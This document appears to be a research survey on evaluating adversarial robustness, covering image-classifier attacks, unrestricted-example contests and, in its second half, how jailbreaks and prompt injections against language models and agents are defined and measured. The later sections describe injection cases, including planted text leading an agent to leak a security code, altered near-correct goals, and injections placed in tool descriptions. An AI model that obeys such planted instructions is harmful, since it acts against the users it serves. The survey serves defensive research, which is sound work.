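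If a defender bans an account after each failed attack, an attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability s loses (1 − s)/s accounts on average for each success. That is one account at s = 0.5 and 19 at s = 0.05. Bans do little against a fixed model that attackers can copy and attack in private. If the model is randomised and attackers can't see the random draw, even an input that worked in private may fail, so bans and randomisation may work better together than either does alone.

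### What disclosure costs

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much a defender loses by revealing its choice of model when the attacker transfers attacks from a surrogate model. The defender deploys either an ordinary model or one trained to resist perturbations, and the attacker chooses a surrogate from the same two kinds. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attacks generally worked better when the surrogate was of the same kind as the target.

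For one attack, VNI-FGSM, the error rates on ImageNet were as follows.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces its choice of model, its best choice is the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error is 36.41%. If both sides choose in secret, the defender uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time at equilibrium, which leads the attacker to use an undefended surrogate 5.3% of the time. The error is then 36.07%, so announcing the choice raises the error by 0.34 percentage points.

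Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender lost 0.18 points from disclosure on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. They conclude that transparency can conflict with security, and suspect that the conflict would be larger in systems where defenders have more options.

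The conflict is narrower than that conclusion suggests, because their transparent defender has to announce one kind of model and always use it. A defender could instead publish that it uses the undefended model 21.5% of the time and keep secret only which model handles each image, just as keys and coin tosses stay secret in a cryptographic game. In a zero-sum game like this one, von Neumann's theorem implies that publishing the probabilities doesn't make the defender worse off.

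Even the largest harm from disclosure is small compared with the effect of testing the wrong attack. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended surrogate added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate of defended models, while the best attack with a defended surrogate added 17.2.

### Which order fits a deployed system

An attacker who sees the classifier before choosing an attack can do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a designer who is unsure of the order can safely assume that the defender moves first. Results for a defender who moves second do not carry over to attackers who can adapt to the classifier.

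The cautious assumption that the defender moves first is accurate for some systems. Anyone can download a model with public weights, and malware authors can buy antivirus software and test their programs on it before releasing them. Fenaux and colleagues also treat attacks that query a model as games in which the defender leads, because the attacker can react to the model's answers. They consider transfer attacks closer to simultaneous play, and more realistic against companies that keep their models secret and limit queries.

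For an online service that can replace its model, who moves first also depends on how long an attack has to keep working. An attacker may need a prohibited picture to stay up on a social network for months, and the network can scan it again with each new model. The attacker then moves first, and a reactive defence may be enough. But someone illegally streaming a boxing match needs to evade detection only until the fight ends. Retraining the model the next morning would be too late, so the model already running has to withstand the attack.

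## Contests and guarantees against unrestricted inputs

An unrestricted attacker doesn't start from a given image, so an evaluator has no original label to reuse and no set of starting images over which to compute an error rate. In 2018, researchers at Google and OpenAI proposed a contest that would take labels from human judges and replace the error rate with the simpler test of whether anyone can find a single error.

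### Bird, bicycle or abstain

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which defenders submit classifiers that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker breaks a classifier with one image that every judge calls a bird and the classifier calls a bicycle, or the reverse. Abstaining on an attacker's image never counts as an error. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people tell them apart easily and machine learning already classifies ordinary test images of them perfectly.

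*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a contest in which attackers get the trained model and all of its code. They may photograph birds, render them in 3D, combine pictures in an image editor or use an image generator. At least three judges then examine each image, which counts only if all of them answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The bird or bicycle must also fill at least half the image, with no part hidden or cut off. It cannot be a toy or a drawing, but a photorealistic rendering is allowed.

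Every few weeks, a review board would pick promising defences and offer a small prize for breaking each one. Teams could also pay to have their own defence included. An attacking team could submit up to ten images a day, and the organisers would publish all the attacks at the end of each week. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool, once the board had rechecked every image the judges had rejected.

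A model that always abstains never makes a mistake, so the organisers require a defence to answer at least 80% of a private set of clean bird and bicycle images and get all of those answers right. (Another passage in the proposal sets the requirement at only 80% accuracy, which would permit some wrong answers.) The defence must also withstand every attack image from earlier rounds.

The coverage rule applies only to clean images, so a defence could abstain on anything that doesn't look like an ordinary photograph. Brown and colleagues accept this. A home assistant that is unsure whom its owner wants to message can ask, so abstaining does little harm, but a self-driving car still has to do something when its vision system abstains. A defender might also try to build a model that recognises the private images and abstains on everything else. The organisers reserved the right to run further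 tests to catch this.

### A warm-up without a contest

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted defences to beat three fixed attacks. Two change pixels without access to gradients. SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on slightly different inputs, while the boundary attack uses only the predicted class and moves along the decision boundary. The third tries a grid of rotations and shifts. The project's repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists these scores, in percent, all at 80% coverage, which means a model could decline to classify a fifth of the images.

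| Model | Clean | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained on ImageNet | 100.0 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Baseline trained on extra bird and bicycle images | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

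The organisers also tested two baselines on a two-class version of MNIST. Both got every clean digit right and every rotated or shifted one wrong. Adversarial training helped only against SPSA, where it raised accuracy from 0% to 19.6%.

The perfect scores in the last row don't show that the model would have survived the contest. To show how little the warm-up proves, Brown and colleagues had written a three-line "defence" that stopped both pixel attacks and left the model otherwise unchanged. It added random noise to the input, so the boundary attack had no fixed boundary to follow, and rounded the output to 0 or 1, so SPSA had no gradient to estimate.

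According to the project's April 2020 status note, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the organisers were checking the December 2019 entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The repository last changed on 17 September 2020, the date still given in Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a similar record updated in December 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests* includes the user question "Has this contest been abandoned ?" There seems to be no public record of a contest round, a defence with a prize attached or a winner, so the contest probably never left its warm-up phase.

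### What the design gives up

The rules exclude many inputs that matter in practice. Brown and Olsson say they wanted to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders, so they discard images that are ambiguous or not obvious. But a car's camera records cyclists half hidden behind vans, and a troll can crop a prohibited picture. The rules also don't count it as an error when a model confidently classifies random noise as a bird, although a similar mistake would count if the model were unlocking a phone. Gilmer and colleagues would call the contest's attackers content-constrained, because their images must clearly show a bird or a bicycle.

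Even with these exclusions, the task was hard to define precisely. One user, posting as davidwagner, asked the organisers what "occluded" meant, which of the supplied images were unambiguous, and whether some training labels were wrong.

Having only two classes also makes the task easier, and this advantage might not carry over to tasks with more classes. Judges can agree unanimously on whether an image shows a bird or a bicycle, but few people could tell ImageNet's dog breeds apart. With more classes, more images fall between two of them and have to be thrown out.

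The contest also doesn't provide a repeatable measurement. A classifier loses if attackers find a single error, whether it errs on one unambiguous image in a billion or on half of them. Whether it survives for 90 days depends on how many people attack it, how skilled they are and how large the prize is. So two laboratories could run the same contest on the same model and get different results, and a defence that nobody attacked would win. The standard rules produce a number that anyone can recompute, though it measures performance against a much weaker attacker.

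Brown and colleagues try to show how much weaker a guarantee is when it covers only small changes to known images, by estimating what share of all possible 229×229 images lies within 16 steps of some ImageNet test image. They give about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, but their own counts work out to about 1 in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Both figures are tiny, but neither is much evidence about attackers, because nearly all possible images are noise that the judges would reject.

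### The 2021 ImageNet competition

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that did take place and solved the labelling problem by again having attackers start from a given image. About a hundred teams received ImageNet photographs that the target models classified correctly, and altered them as much as they liked. There were no defending teams. The organisers chose the target models and replaced them with larger ones after the first stage.

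In the first two stages, the score was the product of three quantities: the share of images that fooled the models, a measure of how natural the whole set looked, and closeness to the originals under LPIPS, the learned distance described earlier. The LPIPS term was meant to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online. In the final stage, five people compared each successful image with its original. A majority decided whether the image had kept its meaning, and all five rated its quality on a five-point scale. An image scored zero if its meaning had changed, and up to one point otherwise.

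The winning team scored 2,210 out of 5,000. Its attack was an ordinary L∞ perturbation with a budget between 4 and 64 steps. For each image, the team raised the budget until the attack also fooled a second group of models not used to make the perturbation. The runner-up put most of its changes into fine detail, to which people are less sensitive. Among the eventual top five, it had ranked fourth on the second stage's machine score, so the human judges ranked the attacks differently from that score.

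A norm-ball attack won an "unrestricted" competition largely because of the scoring. People compared each image with its original and scored its quality, which rewarded small changes. A thick border added to a pirated boxing broadcast to avoid detection would have scored badly, though viewers would still watch. The competition therefore measured how well attackers can fool unseen models while preserving image quality.

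### Transformations withheld from training

Other researchers kept the automatic scoring of the standard rules but tested models on changes that the models' designers had not trained against. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used six such attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. One was an L1 perturbation. The others warped the image, altered its compressed JPEG form, or covered it with fog, snow or a wavy texture called Gabor noise. The attacks use gradients to choose details such as the brightness of each snowflake. Optimised snow caused a classifier to make confident errors, although random snow with brighter flakes hardly affected it.

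Kang and colleagues scored a model's accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack had achieved, so a model that scores 100 does as well as one trained for the attack. On 100 ImageNet classes, an undefended model averaged 14.0 over the six attacks, and the best model trained against L2 perturbations averaged 50.7. Training against L2 and L∞ together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9.

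Training for a larger L∞ budget eventually reduced robustness to the withheld attacks. Between budgets of 4 and 32 steps, the average score against these six attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8, while the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so ranking models by L∞ score alone would have favored the larger budget.

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the paper under the same title. They built 19 attacks and used eight, including wood grain, coloured polygons and pixelation, for the main score. They also ran a human study to check that the images kept their meaning. The figures below are percentages of ImageNet pictures classified correctly. The last column gives each model's accuracy under whichever of the eight attacks lowered it most.

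| Model | Clean | L∞ attack at 4/255 | Average over eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
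| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that Lp robustness isn't necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely against norm-bounded attacks, but its average accuracy under unforeseen attacks is nearly twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50.

That conclusion depends on averaging the eight attacks, as if an attacker picked one at random, but a real attacker would pick the one that works. The JPEG attack always works against ConvNeXt-V2-large, so the model's 19.2% score offers no protection from anyone who knows about that attack. An attacker could also choose the best transformation for each image, combine several, or invent a ninth. A list of transformations, however long, is only a sample of attacks and doesn't describe what an adversary may do. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs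 isn't exhaustive. Each transformation also needs its own limit on strength, so the benchmark has eight debatable budgets instead of one.

The tests are more useful for exposing defences that work against only one kind of change, and they do this successfully. Kang and colleagues ask designers not to train on the listed changes, and the tests will keep working only as long as designers comply.

### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

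Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that a learner can limit its errors even if an adversary chooses every test input freely. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the learner must be able to abstain and must see the whole unlabelled test set before deciding where to do so.

The learner needs both the ability to abstain and access to the test set. If all the training examples are copies of one point, it can only guess the labels of other points, so it must be able to abstain. But if it decides in advance which inputs to accept, an adversary who finds one accepted error can submit it a thousand times. A learner that sees the test set can detect a thousand inputs clustered where it has no training data.

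The proof assumes two classes and one fixed rule that gives the true label of every input, in training and at test time. The rule must belong to a known family of limited complexity, which Goldwasser and colleagues measure by its VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For rules that label a point "yes" only if it lies inside one interval of a number line, d is 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but cannot include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

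Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the training labels.
2. Search the family for a rival that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat until no rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

This works because the true rule belongs to the family and agrees with h on the training data. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs it still accepts, the true rule would be a rival, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new examples from the same distribution.

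With n training examples and n test inputs, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

Whatever the adversary submits, the learner gives wrong answers on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. It also abstains on at most a fraction ε of the inputs as they were before the adversary changed them. The adversary may know the training data, the classifier h and the algorithm. The order of moves favours the defender, who commits to h first but decides where to abstain only after seeing the attack.

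For intervals, with n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, ε is 7.6%. A hundred times as much data reduces it to 0.9%. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, whereas in ordinary learning it is roughly inversely proportional to the amount itself. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for neural networks, bringing ε down to 10% would take nearly seven billion labelled examples and as many test inputs.

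Like the Wasserstein guarantee, this one covers only the average, so with ε at 7.6% an attacker who contributes 1% of the test inputs could succeed with every one of them. It also sets no fixed limit on abstentions when the inputs change. If an adversary replaces 30% of the inputs, the learner may abstain on up to 37.6%. In a natural shift, such as lung scans after the arrival of COVID-19, the rejected scans may be the ones doctors most need to read.

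Waiting for a whole batch of inputs is another drawback. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a detector of offensive images once a day, but a daily check would be too late to stop a pirated live broadcast of a boxing match. The algorithm also needs a procedure that always finds the best-fitting rule in the family, and nobody has an efficient one for neural networks. Finally, the labels must be clean. If the best rule in the family is wrong on a share η of the data, no learner can guarantee that errors and abstentions stay below the order of √η, so 1% label noise could mean something like 10% errors and abstentions.

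In small experiments on handwritten letters, a simple version of the method reached high accuracy and abstained mostly on repeated errors or on capital letters missing from the training data. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) also let the learner examine the test set in advance, but again restricted the adversary to a fixed set of perturbations.

### How much of image space a model calls a cat

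Models can be confident about images that don't resemble their classes, which makes abstaining harder. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the extent of this problem in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each class, they studied the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%.

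They then estimated the dimension of each set, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, their main measure is

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of images spans, based on its variance in each direction. Ten equal variances give 10, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2 because one direction dominates. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class score about 10. The images that an undefended network confidently assigns to a class score about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the most robust networks reduce this to about 250. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the score was above 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was as high for a prompt of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

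Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets of inputs assigned to each class, and random noise lay further from those sets. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set which varies in nearly every direction fills so much of image space that every image lies close to it, including images of other classes. They conclude that networks cannot become robust until the dimensions of these sets fall to human levels.

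The correlation fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. The two measurements also overlap, because random noise varies equally in all directions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the samples keep nearly all the variation of the noise they started from, so a short distance almost automatically produces a high dimension. The comparison with people is uneven too. Salvatore and colleagues measured collections of real photographs, but people would also accept slightly noisy copies of each one, and that noise can point in any of the 3,072 directions.

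Most of the sampled images look like noise to people, so the judges in the bird-or-bicycle contest would have discarded them. But in the most robust networks, a few samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

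## Defining success for attacks on language models

Anyone who can type to a language model can send it any text they like, so its attackers are unrestricted. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a wrong answer, whereas judges in the bird-or-bicycle contest could look at an image and agree on the right one.

For an image classifier, the wrong answer depends on the input. "Guacamole" is right for a photograph of guacamole and wrong for a photograph of a cat. An attacker who swaps one photograph for the other has achieved nothing, and a norm ball rules that swap out. Now suppose a developer never wants a model to write instructions for building explosives. No prompt makes those instructions acceptable, so there is no pointless swap to rule out and no natural boundary to draw around a prompt. The attacker's task changes as follows:

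$$\text{find } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon \text{ and } f(x')\ne y\quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{find any } q \text{ with } s(f(q))=1$$

Here q is a prompt, f(q) is the model's reply, and s is 1 if the reply is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The new task has no original input to perturb, no perturbation budget and no test-set label. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends only on s, and no one has formally defined s for harm.

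### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates the hazard, a type of harm such as violent crime or self-harm, from the attack, the means of bringing it about. Under Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, this attacker is unconstrained because no person has to find the prompt convincing. The attacker needs a useful reply, but that is a condition on the output.

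In a prompt injection, the attacker gives the model instructions that conflict with those it is supposed to follow. *PIAtlas* (2026) calls the injection direct if it arrives in the user's own message, and indirect if it arrives in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. An indirect attacker controls only that material. This attack is content-constrained, like malware, because the planted text must carry an instruction that works. If the user also reads the email, the text may have to look non-suspicious too.

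An attacker who has downloaded a language model can retrain it until it stops refusing, and this attacker fits none of the five classes. Retraining may give them the harmful answer they wanted. This isn't a concern with image classifiers, because an attacker who retrained one would only end up with a bad classifier.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), a position paper that first appeared in 2025, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and a fourth author argue that the move to language models has further slowed a field that was already slow. They examine six research areas, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, and find that it is hard to define success in all six and hard to limit what attackers can do in five.

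Even a precise definition of harmful text wouldn't settle what counts as a successful attack. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the model outputs harmful text, but the user already had it. An evaluator could require the attacker to learn something new, but would then need to know what the attacker knew beforehand.

Attacks on language models are harder to optimise than attacks on image models because text is made of discrete tokens that can't be adjusted by small amounts, so gradients help less. Harm also has no formula, so automated attacks maximise a proxy for it. Rando and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which people still found better attacks than programs did. Weak attacks make a model look more robust than it is. Robustness certificates don't help either, because they require a defined set of inputs and a property that a program can check.

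Evaluation is harder partly because companies change their models without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test. Researchers also need to measure how much usefulness a defence removes, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. They can measure how much a defence harms an image classifier by its accuracy on clean test images, but no single test set covers everything people might ask a chatbot to do. A defended model could pass a test of general knowledge and still refuse a nurse's question about dangerous doses.

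### Using one language model to judge another

Early evaluations searched replies for set phrases. Most now use a second language model to judge whether the reply is harmful. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) formally defines an attack as successful if a judge returns "true" when given the reply and the original harmful request.

Rando and colleagues object that using a model to judge whether an attack succeeded is circular. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. Villa and colleagues' security game had the same problem.

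Judges also apply different standards. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) requires the reply to be relevant, factually correct, in the right order and complete enough to use, so a confident set of instructions that wouldn't work counts as a failed attack. The looser standard suits a developer checking whether the model follows its policy, while the stricter one suits somebody estimating how much real help an attacker gets.

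*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labelers. It ran five attacks on four models and collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. (The text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection. Agreement among judges did not guarantee accuracy, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

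The coin-flip comparison overstates the problem for ordinary use. The sample included only harmless replies that one judge had already wrongly flagged as harmful, so it left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But an attack that generates thousands of replies and keeps one that a judge flags will produce these difficult cases. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate ranked last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful.

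A judge's errors can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured success rate as

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose that α is 50% for two models. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model's replies, it reports 60%. If the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, it reports 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both.

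Comparisons between attacks can be unfair even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The rival got one reply per request, while the new attack got 392 and was counted as successful if any one of them succeeded. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent one model unaltered requests 50 times each, and 83% of the requests produced at least one reply judged harmful. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a different judge.

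Some of the requests in that earlier study weren't harmful. One was a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's policy on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that gives useful answers to such requests gets a worse safety score.

### Is the problem really harder?

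Rando and colleagues report several opposing views, including that the field has finally turned from toy problems to real threats, which are naturally messier. Researchers could have kept to a toy problem, for example by limiting attackers to a prefix of fixed length, but chose not to. Gilmer and colleagues had largely asked for this shift to real threats in 2018. Rando and colleagues don't deny that the threats are real, but they complain that nobody can measure progress against them. The norm ball at least let researchers compare methods on what Rando and colleagues call a necessary condition for robustness.

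Rando and colleagues dispute the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassification because the defender only has to stop certain replies and needn't find the right label for every input. They argue that people can express the same knowledge in many ways, and can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. Preventing a behaviour everywhere is easy only if the model can refuse everything. A useful model has to refuse some requests and answer others that closely resemble them, so the right response still depends on the input.

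Some researchers think it is enough to surround a model with filters and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but say it also prevents outsiders from testing the system properly. Others point out that new models are harder to attack than old ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true on average and deny it only for the worst case, so the title of their paper is stronger than its argument.

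### Simpler goals

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis and put more effort into a remedy. Schwinn is also the contact author of *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They object to benchmarks that combine unrelated goals in one score. For instance, some benchmarks count copying protected text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score might then reflect a design choice unrelated to attacks.

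One proposal is to test narrow behaviours that need no judge, such as using slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another is to train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. The evaluator knows the key, so they can easily check whether an attacker has extracted it. They also know that at least one input makes the model reveal it.

An attacker with an unlimited budget can always fool an image classifier, so a test in which such an attacker fails must be faulty. Language models lack this check because even unlimited attacks on them often fail, and nobody can tell whether the model is secure or the attack is weak. Testing with a key that some input is known to release restores the check, because an attack that fails to extract the key has missed an input that works.

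Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to favour open models, fixed versions and public leaderboards over breaking the newest commercial system. They acknowledge the main objection, that simple tasks may drift away from real threats, as happened with norm-bounded attacks. Testing a model alone also leaves out the filters and monitoring around a real chatbot. A hidden key is a good way to compare attack algorithms, but failure to extract the key doesn't show that the model would refuse dangerous requests. Given the history of the 8/255 bound, people will probably be tempted to treat it as if it did.

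### Outcomes that a program can check

Success is easier to define for prompt injection because the targets are often agents, which are language models connected to tools that can send email, move money or book a hotel. A program can check, for example, whether an email was sent.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds tests on this basis. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. A user might ask how many appointments they have today, while text planted in the agent's data tries to make it send a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 cases. For each task and each goal, a short program checks the simulated accounts, and sometimes the agent's answer, to determine whether it was achieved. *AgentDojo* does not use a language model as the judge because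 an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

The same method measures usefulness. Debenedetti and colleagues report how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack and how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects. An agent that refuses to do anything scores zero on both. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairs.

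Success can be defined more precisely for prompt injection than for harm, but only for one named goal at a time, and somebody still has to choose the definition. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports AgentDojo results under a strict rule, which requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed rule, which also counts attempts. If the agent sends a payment to an account other than the one the attacker named, the attack fails under the strict rule, although the bank's customer may still lose money.

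An agent can also resist every attack goal on the list and still be vulnerable to others. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, suspected that models reject instructions that plainly abandon the user's task but accept ones that seem relevant to it. Suppose a user asks for an announcement of a workshop at 10 a.m. An attacker might try to make the model print "HACKED" instead, or announce the workshop for 11 a.m. Gong and colleagues generated goals like the second by starting from a correct answer and looking for wrong or harmful answers close to it.

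Gong and colleagues tested seven models, allowing three attempts per case. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, attacks achieved the usual fixed goals in 3.2% of language tasks, the nearby incorrect goals in 36.7%, and the nearby harmful ones in 18.4%. They define nearness with a radius ε, which only selects which wrong answers to test and doesn't limit the attacker. A more varied list of goals also brings back the need for a judge, because a small change to an answer may produce another correct one. Language models and people therefore had to check that each altered answer was wrong.

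A precise success condition doesn't specify where the attacker may act. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed identical text either in a tool's output or in the tool description the model reads, and measured success with AgentDojo's checks. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% through the output and 6.8% through the description.

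When the text moved, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (45%) changed order, compared with about 50% for two unrelated rankings. For most models, though, testing tool outputs alone missed little. The median increase from also testing the descriptions was 1.4 percentage points, and a few models accounted for most of the average increase of 9.1 points.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the yes-or-no checks in agent benchmarks are too rigid and the tasks too static. But a check that anyone can repeat has to be rigid, because a more nuanced verdict would require a person or a model to judge the result.

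### Formal definitions from 2026

Several works from 2026 try to state the threat model for language models explicitly. Most still need a judge.

| Work | What it limits | Who or what decides success |
|---|---|---|
| *PIAtlas* | The length of the attacker's text and the place where it enters | A fixed judge that answers yes or no |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | The attack must be an altered version of a given hazardous prompt | A written assessment standard, AILuminate |
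| Chouldechova and colleagues | Whatever conditions the study states, for requests drawn from a stated distribution | An ideal criterion, approximated by a judge |
| Gong and colleagues | The attacker may only insert text at a chosen place | Judgements of replies, or checks on tool calls |

The MLCommons benchmark measures how much a model's behaviour worsens when an attack prompt replaces the original. This measure resembles advantage in cryptography, but somebody still has to judge whether a reply counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a precise definition isn't enough, since one could define a forbidden reply as any that contains the word "hibiscus", which a program could check perfectly but which has nothing to do with safety.

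For agents, the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of an instruction to delete a file, which is legitimate from a user who is tidying up but an attack from a web page. They call an action secure if the agent is pursuing an authorised objective, the action serves that objective, the instruction came from an authenticated source, and information flows only where permissions allow. An indirect prompt injection violates the requirements on the source and the action. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes that benchmarks adopt these four properties as their core definition.

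Checking them requires knowing which input caused an action, where that input came from and what objective the agent was pursuing. Siu and colleagues assign these questions to "oracle functions" and accept that perfect versions may not exist. Their definition is more exact than "harmful" because it lists what a judge would have to find out, but it doesn't provide a method for finding it out.

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) defines attack success using exact planted markers. In one of its three games, the agent reads a record containing a secret string that belongs to another customer, and the attacker wins if that string appears in the reply. The other games use a planted instruction and a forbidden action. The attacker's advantage is the success rate minus the rate at which the marker appears in matched harmless cases. A text search can decide every case, but it misses an agent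 that paraphrases the secret. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this, and claim only that a marker in the reply proves a violation, while its absence does not rule one out. Their definition of security covers every efficient adversary, but their experiments cover only a fixed set of attacks on two very small models.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the definition closest to a cryptographic one. The definition applies to agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted, and whose tool calls all pass through a monitor that can block them. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection lets the attacker distinguish two values of the user's private data only if the attacker could also distinguish them by interacting with the reference agent.

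Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals only what an ordinary request would, so it doesn't count as a leak. An injected instruction to include her password reset code does count, because no email would make the reference agent send it. The reference agent's behaviour determines what may be disclosed, so nobody has to judge harm or write a list of permitted disclosures.

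This definition lets Dongol prove results that cover attacks nobody has tried. The agent is secure, whatever its plan, if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use. A computer has checked the proof, which assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the model's decision to obey doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

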